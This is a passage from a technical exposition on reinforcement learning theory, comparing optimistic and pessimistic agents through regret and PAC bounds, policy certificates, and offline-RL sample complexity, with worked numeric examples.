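where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\rho^*$ is the highest average reward per step that any policy earns in the long run. There is no discounting. If the agent acts in episodes, its regret is usually the sum over episodes of the best expected return minus the expected return of the policy it used.

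PAC-MDP bounds and regret treat irreversible mistakes differently. Strehl and Littman imagine an environment in which the first action leads permanently to one of two regions, one with large rewards and one with small rewards. An agent that enters the poor region and behaves perfectly there makes only one mistake by the PAC-MDP count, which compares it with the best policy from its current state. Its regret, measured against an agent in the rich region, grows at every step. Jaksch and colleagues exclude such environments by assuming a finite diameter $D$, which is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes to travel between the two states that are farthest apart.

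### Planning for the best model

The algorithm that Strehl and Littman analyse is Model-based Interval Estimation, or MBIE. Around each pair's observed frequencies it puts the $L_1$ ball from Weissman's bound, which a robust agent could use unchanged. For known rewards, MBIE then solves

$$v(s) = \max_a \max_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)} \left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, p\cdot v\,\right].$$

This is the robust Bellman equation with the inner minimum replaced by a maximum. In the earlier example with three next states worth 0, 50 and 100, the average under the observed frequencies was 75, and the robust agent planned with 56.9. MBIE moves the same 0.181 of probability toward the best state instead of the worst and plans with 89.1. MBIE assigns the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$ for rewards between 0 and 1, to an action it has never tried, while a robust agent assumes that the action leads to the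 worst state.

An optimistic agent explores because it acts on value estimates that are probably too high. If the set contains the true model, the optimistic value of the chosen policy is at least the true optimum, so the policy is close to optimal whenever its true value is close to its optimistic value. If its true value is far below, the policy must be visiting state-action pairs whose sets are still large. Each visit adds data that shrink those sets, so the agent can act badly only while it is still learning. A pessimistic agent lacks this mechanism because it avoids the pairs it has the least data on.

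Strehl and Littman prove that MBIE takes at most on the order of $S^2A/(\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6)$ poor steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With three states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ on a scale from 0 to 20, this bound is about a billion steps, even without constants and logarithmic factors.

UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, applies the same idea to average reward. It computes a policy for the best model in its set and follows it until the number of visits to some pair has doubled, then computes a new set and policy. At step $t$, a pair with $n$ observations has an $L_1$ radius of

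$$\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\,\ln(2At/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With three states, two actions, $\delta = 0.05$ and 100 observations at step 1,000, this radius is 2.18, so the set still contains every distribution. Weissman's radius for a preset count was 0.363. The radius is larger here partly because the proof requires the set at step $t$ to miss the true model with probability at most $\delta/(15t^6)$. This keeps the total reward lost when sets miss the true model below about $\sqrt T$.

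With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

$$34\,DS\sqrt{AT\ln(T/\delta)}.$$

The main term in the regret bound comes from adding up the radii. When containment holds, each visit to a state-action pair adds at most about $D$ times the pair's radius to the regret, since the optimistic values of any two states differ by at most $D$. The radius falls like $\sqrt{S/n}$, and the sum of $1/\sqrt n$ over the first $n$ visits is at most $2\sqrt n$. The total over all $SA$ pairs, which share $T$ visits, is largest when the visits are spread evenly, so it is at most $2\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying by $D\sqrt S$ gives a term of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$.

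Regret therefore grows more slowly than $T$, and the average loss per step goes to zero. But with three states, two actions and a diameter of 3, the bound stays above $T$, the most an agent could lose, for about the first 3.4 million steps.

### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the risky one gives a random reward between 0 and 1 that averaged 0.6 in ten trials. Hoeffding's half-width at the 95 per cent level is 0.43, so the confidence interval for the risky action's mean reward runs from 0.17 to 1.

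A pessimist compares the lower ends, 0.5 and 0.17, and takes the safe action. Its certificate of 0.5 is exact. But taking the safe action gives no data about the risky one, so the interval never changes and the pessimist never switches. If the risky action's true mean is 0.6, the pessimist loses 0.1 per step, or 100 over 1,000 steps.

An optimist compares the upper ends, 0.5 and 1, and takes the risky action until that action's upper end falls below 0.5. It checks after every trial, so it needs a confidence sequence, and this example uses the one with an explicit formula from the previous section. If the true mean is 0.3 and the new trials also average 0.3, the optimist stops taking the risky action after 94 more trials, having lost about 19 in reward. The table gives the reward each agent loses over 1,000 steps, compared with always taking the better action.

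| True mean of the risky action | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 19 |
| 0.44 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 0 |

The optimist's loss is greatest when the risky action is only slightly worse than the safe one. If the difference is $g$, detecting it takes about $1/g^2$ trials with a loss of $g$ each, so the total loss is about $1/g$. It also cannot exceed $gT$. Both limits equal $\sqrt T$ when $g = 1/\sqrt T$, which is why regret bounds contain a square root. The pessimist's loss instead grows in proportion to $T$.

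The optimist does better in this comparison only if the agent will make many similar decisions and can survive the bad ones. For a single decision, the optimist's data guarantee an expected reward of only 0.17, compared with 0.5 for the pessimist's.

### The best known regret rates

Jaksch and colleagues prove that, for large enough $T$, every algorithm has expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ in some environment. UCRL2's regret bound is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{DS}$. Later work replaced the diameter with the span, the largest difference in long-run total reward between two starting states, which is never larger than $D$. The best possible rate is then $\sqrt{\text{span}\cdot SAT}$. A 2019 algorithm reached this rate, but it was computationally inefficient and needed to know the span. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang,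 2024) gives an efficient algorithm that reaches the rate up to logarithmic factors without knowing the span.

Their algorithm attains this rate only once $T$ exceeds $\text{span}^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$. With a span of 2, three states and two actions, this is about $10^{28}$ steps. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) reduces the threshold to $\text{span}^2S^3A$, which is 216 steps in the same example. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.

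For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ when $K$ is large. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that matches the best possible rate for every $K$, up to logarithmic factors. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) removes the logarithms for large $K$, giving a bound on the expected regret that is optimal up to a constant.

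Earlier algorithms add a bonus to each estimated value that is large enough to keep every estimate above the true optimum with high probability, and this margin adds to the regret. The new algorithm gives up this strict optimism. The logarithm in its bonus shrinks as a state-action pair is visited more often, so an estimate may fall below the true optimum. The proof bounds the average reward lost to these errors. These errors are acceptable in a regret guarantee because regret is a sum, and small or rare errors add little to it. A certificate, however, is a single number that someone may rely on, and it is false if the estimate falls on the wrong side of the true value.

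### Why one guarantee does not imply another

The pessimist has a valid certificate and is suboptimal at every step, so a certificate implies neither low regret nor a near-optimal policy.

An agent with low regret can still be following a bad policy at any given time. Suppose an agent follows the worst policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best policy in all the others. After $K$ episodes its regret is at most $H\sqrt K$, which grows with $K$ at the best possible rate, yet it uses the worst policy infinitely often. *Unifying PAC and Regret* proves that this can happen under any regret bound that grows without limit. In its example, an algorithm that chooses medical treatments could have optimal regret and still give infinitely many patients the worst treatment.

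We can still get a good policy from a low-regret agent by stopping it after $K$ episodes and choosing one of its $K$ policies uniformly at random. The expected shortfall of that policy is the expected regret divided by $K$. If the regret is about $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, the shortfall reaches $\varepsilon$ when $K$ is about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, which is also the PAC rate in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*. The returned policy is good in expectation, but the agent may still run harmful policies during the $K$ episodes.

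A PAC guarantee allows a permanent loss of up to $\varepsilon$. In the example with two actions, an agent that wants an error of at most 0.1 can plan to try the risky action 185 times in total, which makes Hoeffding's half-width 0.1, and then keep whichever action has the higher average. With probability at least 0.95, its choice is within 0.1 of the best. If the risky action's true mean is 0.45 but its observed average is 0.51, the agent takes it forever and its regret grows by 0.05 per step. Many PAC algorithms behave this way because they stop learning once they have found an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy.

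If an agent makes at most $C/\varepsilon^2$ errors larger than $\varepsilon$ and can lose at most 1 per episode, its regret over $T$ episodes is at most about $C/\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon T$. When $T$ is known, choosing $\varepsilon$ of order $T^{-1/3}$ minimizes this bound, which is then of order $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$. *Unifying PAC and Regret* shows that no better conversion is possible in general.

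No algorithm can have both a finite limit on the number of $\varepsilon$-errors, for small $\varepsilon$, and an expected regret that grows more slowly than $T$ in every environment. Suppose one action has a mean reward of $1/2+\varepsilon$ and another has a mean reward of $1/2$, and that with high probability the agent tries the second only finitely often. In another environment, the second action has a mean reward of $1/2+2\varepsilon$ and the first is unchanged. With positive probability, the second action's early results match those from the first environment, and the agent stops trying it for good. The agent then loses $\varepsilon$ on average at every later step, so its expected regret is proportional to $T$.

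PAC guarantees and regret bounds do not show how much reward a policy earns. If the best policy earns 0.15, a policy within 0.1 of it may earn only 0.05. A PAC-MDP agent may also be unable to tell when its policy has become near-optimal. Strehl and Littman deliberately do not require it to, noting that the agent might then have to estimate the value of its own policy, which complicates the algorithm.

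### Uniform-PAC

*Unifying PAC and Regret* proposes a stronger condition called uniform-PAC. Let $N_\varepsilon$ be the number of episodes, over an infinite run, in which the agent's policy falls short of the best by more than $\varepsilon$. An algorithm is uniform-PAC if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $N_\varepsilon$ stays below a fixed polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the problem for every $\varepsilon > 0$ simultaneously. This rules out a permanent error, which would exceed some smaller $\varepsilon$ infinitely often, so the agent's policies converge to optimal ones with the same probability.

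The condition also implies low regret. If $N_\varepsilon \le C/\varepsilon^2$ for every $\varepsilon$, the regret after $T$ episodes is at most

$$\int_0^\infty \min\left\{T, \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\right\} d\varepsilon = 2\sqrt{CT}.$$

The integral adds up the number of episodes whose loss exceeds $\varepsilon$, over all levels $\varepsilon$. The tighter limit on that number is $T$ when $\varepsilon$ is below $\sqrt{C/T}$ and $C/\varepsilon^2$ when it is above, so each range contributes at most $\sqrt{CT}$. This regret bound does not contradict the impossibility result, because it may fail with probability $\delta$. When it fails, the agent may permanently abandon the best action, which is enough to make the expected regret proportional to $T$.

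UCRL2 is not uniform-PAC. The logarithm in the radius of its confidence intervals contains the current time, so the interval for a neglected action slowly widens until the agent tries that action again, and this happens infinitely often. The uniform-PAC algorithm UBEV uses intervals that depend only on the action's own count and shrink like $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$, so a bad action that the agent has ruled out stays ruled out. However, the user of a uniform-PAC algorithm cannot tell which episodes are the bad ones.

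### Certificates for a learning agent

Dann, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Certificates*, require the agent to output, before each episode $k$, its policy, an interval for that policy's expected return, and an upper bound $\epsilon_k$ on how far that return falls short of the best possible. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the intervals and bounds are correct in every episode. An agent could satisfy this trivially by always giving the widest possible interval, so the definition also limits either the sum of the $\epsilon_k$ or the number of times $\epsilon_k$ exceeds any given threshold.

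An optimistic agent can compute both quantities with little extra computation. Planning with the best model in the confidence set gives an upper bound on the best return, and evaluating the chosen policy under the worst model in the same set gives a lower bound on that policy's return. The difference between these bounds is a valid $\epsilon_k$. In the example with two actions, the agent would report an expected reward between 0.17 and 1, which is at most 0.83 below the best return. A user could then decide whether to allow the trial.

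Dann and colleagues prove that the limit on how often $\epsilon_k$ exceeds a threshold makes the algorithm uniform-PAC. This limit usually gives a regret bound too. For ordinary finite problems, they found that computing the lower bounds also improves exploration, and their algorithm was the first with a PAC bound that is optimal up to logarithmic factors and lower-order terms. However, the certificates do not make exploration safe. If a user blocks every policy with a guaranteed reward below 0.5, the optimistic algorithm behaves like the pessimistic one and never tries the risky action.

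### Bounding the best value from both sides

Statistical model checking also plans for both the worst and the best model, but does so to measure the best achievable value. In the sampling loop that Kueffner and colleagues describe, planning for the worst model gives a lower bound $a$, planning for the best gives an upper bound $b$, and the program stops once $b-a$ is below a chosen $\varepsilon$. If the intervals are valid, the true optimal value lies between $a$ and $b$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

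The policy that attains the lower bound is certified to earn at least $a$, and no policy earns more than $b$, so this policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. The method does not limit losses during sampling, and Kueffner and colleagues note that it deliberately explores unsafe states. It is therefore better suited to a simulator than to a real setting such as a hospital.

In this field, "PAC" describes a reported number that is within $\varepsilon$ of the true optimal value with probability at least $1-\delta$, as in the work of Meggendorfer and colleagues. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, it usually describes a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, or an agent that makes a limited number of $\varepsilon$-errors. An accurate estimate of the optimal value need not reveal how to achieve it, and an algorithm can find a near-optimal policy without accurately estimating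 its return.

The two tasks can also need different amounts of data. In the example, 185 planned trials of the risky action are enough to choose an action within 0.1 of the best. If the observed average stays at 0.6, narrowing the interval for the best mean reward to a width of 0.1 takes 738 trials.

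## What a pessimistic policy achieves from a fixed dataset

A certificate does not establish how much more another policy would have earned. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data. Researchers have bounded how much less a pessimistic policy earns than a better policy in this setting. The bound depends mainly on how often the dataset contains the states the better policy would visit and the actions it would take there.

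### The two parts of the suboptimality gap

The suboptimality gap is the true return of a comparison policy $\pi^*$, usually the best one, minus the true return of the learned policy $\hat\pi$. Let $V(\pi)$ be a policy's true return and $\hat V(\pi)$ its robust value. Wang, Xiong and Zou (2023), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, split the gap by subtracting and adding the learned policy's robust value:

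$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \left[\,V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\hat\pi)\,\right] + \left[\,\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\,\right].$$

If the uncertainty set contains the true model, the second part is at most zero by the lower-bound theorem. The first part is at most $V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)$, because the learned policy's robust value is at least as high as that of the comparison policy $\pi^*$. The gap therefore cannot exceed the amount by which the robust value of $\pi^*$ understates its true value. This bound holds however poorly the data cover other policies.

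The courier's records allowed breakdown probabilities from 0 to 0.3. If the true probability is 0.1, the best policy is never to check the chain. That policy is worth 917 euros and has a robust value of 787, so the robust policy earns at most 130 euros less than the best one. The actual difference is 17 euros, because the robust policy of checking every morning earns 900.

To see where the first part comes from, let $\hat v$ be the robust value function and $g(s)$ the comparison policy's true value in state $s$ minus $\hat v(s)$. Since $\hat v(s)$ is a maximum over actions, it is at least the robust value of taking the comparison policy's action $a=\pi^*(s)$. Subtracting the two Bellman equations gives

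$$g(s) \le \gamma\, p^*_{s,a}\cdot g + b(s), \qquad b(s) = \gamma\left[\,p^*_{s,a}\cdot\hat v - \min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)} p\cdot\hat v\,\right].$$

The term $b(s)$ is the loss from pessimism in a single step. Applying the inequality to the next state, then to the one after that, and so on, adds up these losses along the path of the comparison policy:

$$V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^*(s)\,b(s).$$

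Here $d^*(s)$ is the share of discounted time that the comparison policy spends in state $s$. A state that policy never visits has weight zero, so even a very large uncertainty set there adds nothing to the bound.

### Measuring data coverage

The loss $b(s)$ is large if the dataset contains few observations of the comparison policy's action in $s$, and it matters more if the policy visits $s$ often. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, combine the two in one number. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability that a random record in the dataset concerns the pair $(s,a)$, and let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that the comparison policy spends on it. The single-policy concentrability coefficient is

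$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

It is at least 1, since both sets of shares add up to 1, and it equals 1 only if the data have the same distribution that the comparison policy would produce.

Suppose that 90 per cent of the courier's records are days with a check, 9 per cent are days without one, and 1 per cent are days in the repair shop. If the breakdown probability is 0.1, a courier who never checks spends 91.7 per cent of discounted time working without a check and 8.3 per cent in the shop. Dividing these by their shares of the records gives 10.2 and 8.3, so $C$ is 10.2. For always checking, $C$ is $1/0.9$, or 1.1. The records are therefore much better evidence about always checking than about never checking. If they contained no day without a check, $C$ for never checking would be infinite and the bounds below would give no guarantee.

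Older theory required a bound on this ratio for every policy, so the dataset had to cover even the states and actions that only bad policies use. The single-policy coefficient requires data only where the comparison policy goes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, weaken the requirement further by replacing $d^*(s,a)$ with $1/S$ wherever $d^*(s,a)$ exceeds $1/S$. In the courier example, this clipping lowers the coefficient from 10.2 to 8.3. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues prove their bounds for both versions, while Rashidinejad and colleagues prove theirs for the original.

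The algorithms don't need $C$ as an input, but an agent cannot compute it because it depends on the true transition model and usually on the unknown best policy. A bound containing $C$ therefore describes how performance improves with data but, unlike a certificate, doesn't give the user a number to rely on.

The theory also assumes that the state-action pairs in the $N$ records are drawn independently from $\mu$. The count of each pair then does not depend on the recorded next states, so the difficulties with trajectories do not arise.

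### A set that contains the truth and a smaller one that may not

Wang and colleagues first use an $L_1$ ball with radius $\sqrt{S\ln(SA/\delta)/(2n)}$ for a state-action pair with $n$ observations. They express it in total variation distance, which is half the $L_1$ distance. With two actions and $\delta=0.05$, this radius is smaller than Weissman's for fewer than eight states, so Weissman's bound does not justify it there. This does not affect the result below, which concerns growth in $S$. If a pair never occurred, they set its estimated reward to zero and make the empirical model stay in the same state forever, which discourages the agent from choosing it.

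To leave a gap of at most $\varepsilon$, this method needs a number of records of the order of

$$\frac{S^2\,C}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithms. The exponents follow from the sum of the losses $b(s)$. Values differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so each loss is at most about $\sqrt{S/n}/(1-\gamma)$. The comparison policy's pair in state $s$ has roughly $N\mu$ observations, which is at least $N d^*(s)/C$. The weighted sum of the losses is therefore at most about

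$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{SC}{N}}\,\sum_s \sqrt{d^*(s)} \;\le\; \frac{S}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}},$$

because the sum of the square roots of $S$ shares is at most $\sqrt S$. Multiplying by the remaining factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ and solving for $N$ gives the result. One factor of $S$ comes from the size of the ball and the other from spreading the data over $S$ states.

Only the second of these factors is unavoidable. The ball controls the error of the whole distribution, although the agent needs only one average, $p\cdot\hat v$. Wang and colleagues' second set bounds a different distance, the chi-square divergence, which weights squared differences by the inverse of the observed frequency:

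$$\sum_{s'} \frac{\left(p(s')-\hat p(s')\right)^2}{\hat p(s')} \;\le\; \frac{48}{n}\,\ln\frac{4SAN}{(1-\gamma)\delta}.$$

If $\rho$ denotes the right-hand side, the adversary can lower the average next-state value by at most $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat v)}$, where $\mathrm{Var}(\hat v)$ is the variance of the next state's value under the observed frequencies. The number of states appears only in the logarithm, which removes a factor of $S$ from the required number of records.

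The variance also saves a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. In any one state it could be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, up to a constant, but it cannot be that large at every step. The discounted variances along a path add up to roughly the variance of the total return, which is itself at most of that order. Averaged over the comparison policy's path, the variance per step is therefore only of order $1/(1-\gamma)$. The method needs about

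$$\frac{S\,C}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

records, which is the minimax rate, meaning that no method can do better in the hardest problems with the same $S$, $C$ and $\gamma$, apart from constants and logarithms. For $S=100$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the two requirements differ by a factor of $S/(1-\gamma) = 10{,}000$.

The better rate applies only once $N$ exceeds a minimum of order $1/((1-\gamma)\,SC\mu_{\min}^2)$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest pair that the data source produces. When every pair is equally common, Wang and colleagues give a minimum of order $SA^2/(1-\gamma)$, or 160,000 records for 100 states, four actions and $\gamma=0.99$. But if a single pair makes up one record in a million, the minimum is of order $10^{12}$ for $C=1$ and the same $S$ and $\gamma$, even if the comparison policy never uses that pair.

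The constants also matter. Wang and colleagues present the chi-square set as a subset of the $L_1$ ball, but with the constant of 48, this is true only when there are at least several hundred states. With 100 states, some distributions in the chi-square set lie outside the ball. The factor of 10,000 therefore describes how the two requirements grow with the size of the problem, and is not a reliable estimate of the reduction for a particular dataset.

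The robust approach was tested on a randomly generated problem with 30 states and 20 actions and on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent must cross a four-by-four grid without falling into a hole. One dataset came from random actions, and the other used the optimal action in half of its records. The dataset grew by 40 records at a time, and each experiment was repeated ten times. The robust agent found the optimal policy with relatively little data, at a similar rate to Li and colleagues' method. Planning in the empirical model took much longer and sometimes settled on a worse policy.

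### Near-optimal without a certificate

The chi-square set is not guaranteed to contain the true distribution. If a possible next state never occurred in the data, its observed frequency is zero, and any distribution that gives it positive probability is infinitely far from the observed distribution. The set then excludes the true distribution, no matter how large its radius is.

Consider a state whose only action gives a reward of 1 per step and fails with probability 0.01, leading to an absorbing state with zero reward. With $\gamma=0.95$, the action is worth 16.8. With probability 0.37, a hundred observations contain no failure, so the chi-square set contains only the empirical distribution and the robust value is 20. The 95 per cent Hoeffding interval for the failure probability then extends to 0.136, which gives a valid lower bound of 5.6 on the value. Since there is only one action,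 the chi-square policy has zero suboptimality gap, but its computed value is too high by 3.2.

In the decomposition, the smaller set reduces the first part of the gap but allows the second part to be positive. Wang and colleagues prove that the second part shrinks like $1/N$ and the first like $1/\sqrt N$, so the second eventually has little effect on the gap. They acknowledge that the robust value "may not be a conservative estimation", although they later call it pessimistic. The example shows that it can exceed the true value. A user who wants a good policy may accept this, but one who has to promise a minimum return should not use the robust value as that minimum.

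### Subtracting a penalty

A robust agent can also be described without an adversary. The robust update of a state-action pair equals the update in the empirical model minus a penalty:

$$r + \gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P} p\cdot v \;=\; r + \gamma\,\hat p\cdot v - b, \qquad b = \gamma\left[\,\hat p\cdot v - \min_{p\in\mathcal P} p\cdot v\,\right].$$

In the example with next states worth 0, 50 and 100, the empirical average is 75 and the worst average is 56.9, so the penalty is 18.1 before discounting. This penalty is half the radius of the $L_1$ ball times the difference between the highest and lowest values.

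Lower-confidence-bound methods choose the penalty $b$ directly, without constructing an uncertainty set. The penalty must be at least as large as the error in $\gamma\,\hat p\cdot v$, but only for the value functions $v$ that arise during the computation. This requirement is weaker than containment, which bounds the error for every $v$.

Rashidinejad and colleagues use a Hoeffding-type penalty, $\sqrt{L/n}/(1-\gamma)$, where $L$ is a logarithmic term with a large constant. They split the dataset at random into one part for each round of value iteration, plus one for the starting policy. The value function from the previous round is then independent of the records used in the current round. Its average over the observed next states is an average of independent bounded numbers, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without the factor of $S$. They also replace a state's value and action only when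 the new value is higher. With high probability, the computed value is then a certified lower bound on the true value of the policy. The method needs on the order of $SC/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$ records.

Li and colleagues reach the minimax rate with a penalty based on the variance. Leaving out a cap of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and a small correction, it is

$$b = \max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{c\,\ell\,\mathrm{Var}(v)}{n}},\;\; \frac{2c\,\ell}{(1-\gamma)\,n}\right\}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{N}{(1-\gamma)\delta},$$

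with a constant $c$. They reuse all the data in every round, so the value function depends on the same records as the estimated probabilities. To handle this, they compare the original problem with one in which a single state is absorbing and pays a suitable reward. The solution of the modified problem does not depend on the records from that state, but it is almost the same as the original solution. This allows the proof to apply a concentration inequality as if the two were independent.

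The second term of the penalty covers the case in which the chi-square set gives a wrong value. After a hundred observations without a failure, the variance is zero, but the second term is still positive. With $c=144$, the value in Li and colleagues' proof, the penalty for the example reaches its cap of 20 and the computed value is 0. The chi-square set gave 20, which looked informative but was wrong. The value of 0 is a correct lower bound, but it is too low to be useful.

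The table compares orders of magnitude for $S=100$, $\gamma=0.99$, $C=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, with returns between 0 and 100. It omits all constants and logarithms.

| Method | Records needed | Example | Is the computed value a lower bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, $L_1$ ball | $S^2C/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ | $10^{12}$ | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, chi-square set | $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$, above a minimum size | $10^{8}$ | Not always |
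| Rashidinejad and colleagues | $SC/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$ | $10^{12}$ | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | $10^{8}$ | Yes, by design |

The last row shows that a near-optimal rate and a lower bound can in principle be achieved together, but it is difficult to get both from a simple uncertainty set. A set that reproduced Li and colleagues' penalty would have to change with the value function in every round, and Wang and colleagues rejected such a set as too intricate. A later section describes Bayesian sets that take the value function into account.

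Li and colleagues' result also holds for every accuracy $\varepsilon$, with no minimum dataset size. An earlier method for episodes of $H$ steps reached the best rate only after about $H^9SC$ records, which is $5\times10^{13}$ for $H=20$, $S=100$ and $C=1$. The dataset can have far fewer records than the model has transition probabilities ($S^2A$). The agent then cannot estimate the model, but it still finds a good policy because it needs only a few averages under that model.

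These results establish how the required number of records grows but give little indication of its size. For the problem in the table, Li and colleagues prove that with about 4,000 records, every method misses the target with probability at least 1/8 in at least one of two particular environments. They prove that $3\times10^{14}$ times a logarithm is enough. The upper and lower bounds have the same rate, but their constants differ by a factor of 76 billion. The penalties in the other proofs are just as conservative. Rashidinejad and colleagues divide the dataset into parts. With a million records, four actions and $\delta=0.05$, each part contains 723 records, but a pair needs about 34,000 records in one part before the penalty falls below the highest possible return. They note that the division is unnecessary in practice.

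### Is pessimism the right rule?

Pessimism protects an agent from choosing an action because of a few lucky outcomes. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and appears 480 times in the data. Twenty other actions each appear once, and each gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. With probability 0.997, at least one of the twenty has an observed reward of 1. A greedy agent, which picks the action with the highest observed average, then chooses such an action and receives 0.25 less on average than the first action gives. A pessimistic agent subtracts Hoeffding's half-width from each observed average. This leaves 0.42 for the first action and less than zero for each of the others, so the agent chooses the first.

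Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that more data of the same kind may not help the greedy agent. For any dataset size $N \ge 500$, there is a problem in which the best action makes up more than 90 per cent of the data and the greedy agent still loses nearly 0.3 on average. In the same setting, the pessimistic agent's loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, nevertheless dispute that theory favours pessimism. They study a single choice among $k$ actions, where action $i$ has $n_i$ observations, and consider all rules that choose the action with the highest value of

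$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the observed average reward. A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, a positive one makes it optimistic, and zero makes it greedy. They prove that for every $\alpha$ within the usual confidence margin, the expected loss in the worst problem is at most of order $\sqrt{\ln(k/\delta)/n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest count and $\delta$ a small number that depends on the counts. No rule can guarantee a loss below the order of $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$. By the minimax standard, then, all three rules are optimal up to a logarithmic factor. (If all counts are equal, they choose the same action anyway.)

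The two results are consistent because they take the worst case over different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the best action makes up at least a fraction $1/C$ of the data. Xiao and colleagues fix the counts and allow any action to be the best, including the one with the fewest observations. If one of the twenty rare actions always gave a reward of 1, the pessimistic policy would pass it over and lose 0.5 in reward. The case for pessimism thus depends on assuming that whoever collected the data often chose a good action, which cannot be confirmed from the dataset.

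Xiao and colleagues also describe when each rule does well. Pessimistic choice needs many observations of one good action. Optimistic choice needs many observations of every action that is worse than some good one, so that all of those actions can be ruled out. Greedy choice needs both. The pessimistic condition is easier to meet. Suppose five of ten actions, picked at random, have many observations and the other five have one each. The loss bound for pessimistic choice is then lower than the bound for optimistic choice with probability at least 0.996, because the optimistic bound can be as low only if the five well-observed actions are exactly the five worst. This compares upper bounds, not actual losses, but simulations on up to 10,000 problems for each number of actions gave similar results. With two actions, pessimism and optimism were each best in half of the problems, and the share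 in which pessimism was best approached 1 as the number of actions grew. People who collect data also tend to avoid bad actions, which makes the optimistic condition even less likely to hold.

Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule for learning from a fixed dataset comes close to the best possible result in every problem, although such rules exist for agents that explore. They construct two problems, with the first action better in one and the second action better in the other. A rule that slightly favours the first action does extremely well in the first problem and is still acceptable in the worst case, and a rule that slightly favours the second does extremely well in the second problem. Whatever rule is used, its loss in one of the two problems exceeds that of the rule specialised for that problem by a factor that grows exponentially with $\sqrt{n_{\min}}$. For one choice of constants,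 the factor is at least 15 when $n_{\min}$ is 100 and 189 when it is 400.

To separate the rules, they propose to divide the loss in each problem by the difficulty of predicting the best action's reward, for an estimator that already knows which action is best. By this criterion the pessimist is optimal up to a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln N}$, while the ratio for the greedy and optimistic rules can grow without limit. The proof idea resembles the decomposition above. If every observed average is within $b_i$ of the true mean $\mu_i$ and the pessimist picks action $j$, then

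$$\mu^* - \mu_j \;\le\; \mu^* - (\hat\mu_j - b_j) \;\le\; \mu^* - (\hat\mu_{*} - b_{*}) \;\le\; 2b_{*},$$

where the star marks the best action. The criterion forgives large losses in problems where the best action has few observations, which are the problems in which pessimism fails. It is therefore a precise description of what pessimism is good for, and somebody who cares equally about all problems has no reason to adopt it.

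A Bayesian who trusts the prior can justify acting greedily, which means choosing the action with the highest posterior mean reward. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) measures performance by the suboptimality gap averaged over the prior and the data. For any dataset, the greedy action has at least as high an expected reward under the posterior as any other, including the one a pessimist would choose. This remains true after averaging over datasets, so no policy has a smaller average gap than the greedy one.

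This greedy agent uses posterior means in place of raw averages, so the result depends on the prior. Under a uniform prior, an action with one success in one trial has a posterior mean of 2/3, so the agent would still prefer it to a certain 0.5. If actions of this kind usually succeed a quarter of the time, as in the example, the uniform prior is wrong and the agent does worse than if it had taken the certain 0.5. Pessimism makes most sense for users who don't trust a prior, or who need a bound that holds with high probability and not just good results on average.

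### Improving on the current policy

The best policy may be a poor standard of comparison, because the dataset may hardly cover it. Most records come from a policy already in use, such as a hospital's current treatment rules, and the practical question is whether a new policy would do better. The dataset usually covers the current policy well, and if the records have exactly the distribution this policy produces, its coefficient $C$ is 1.

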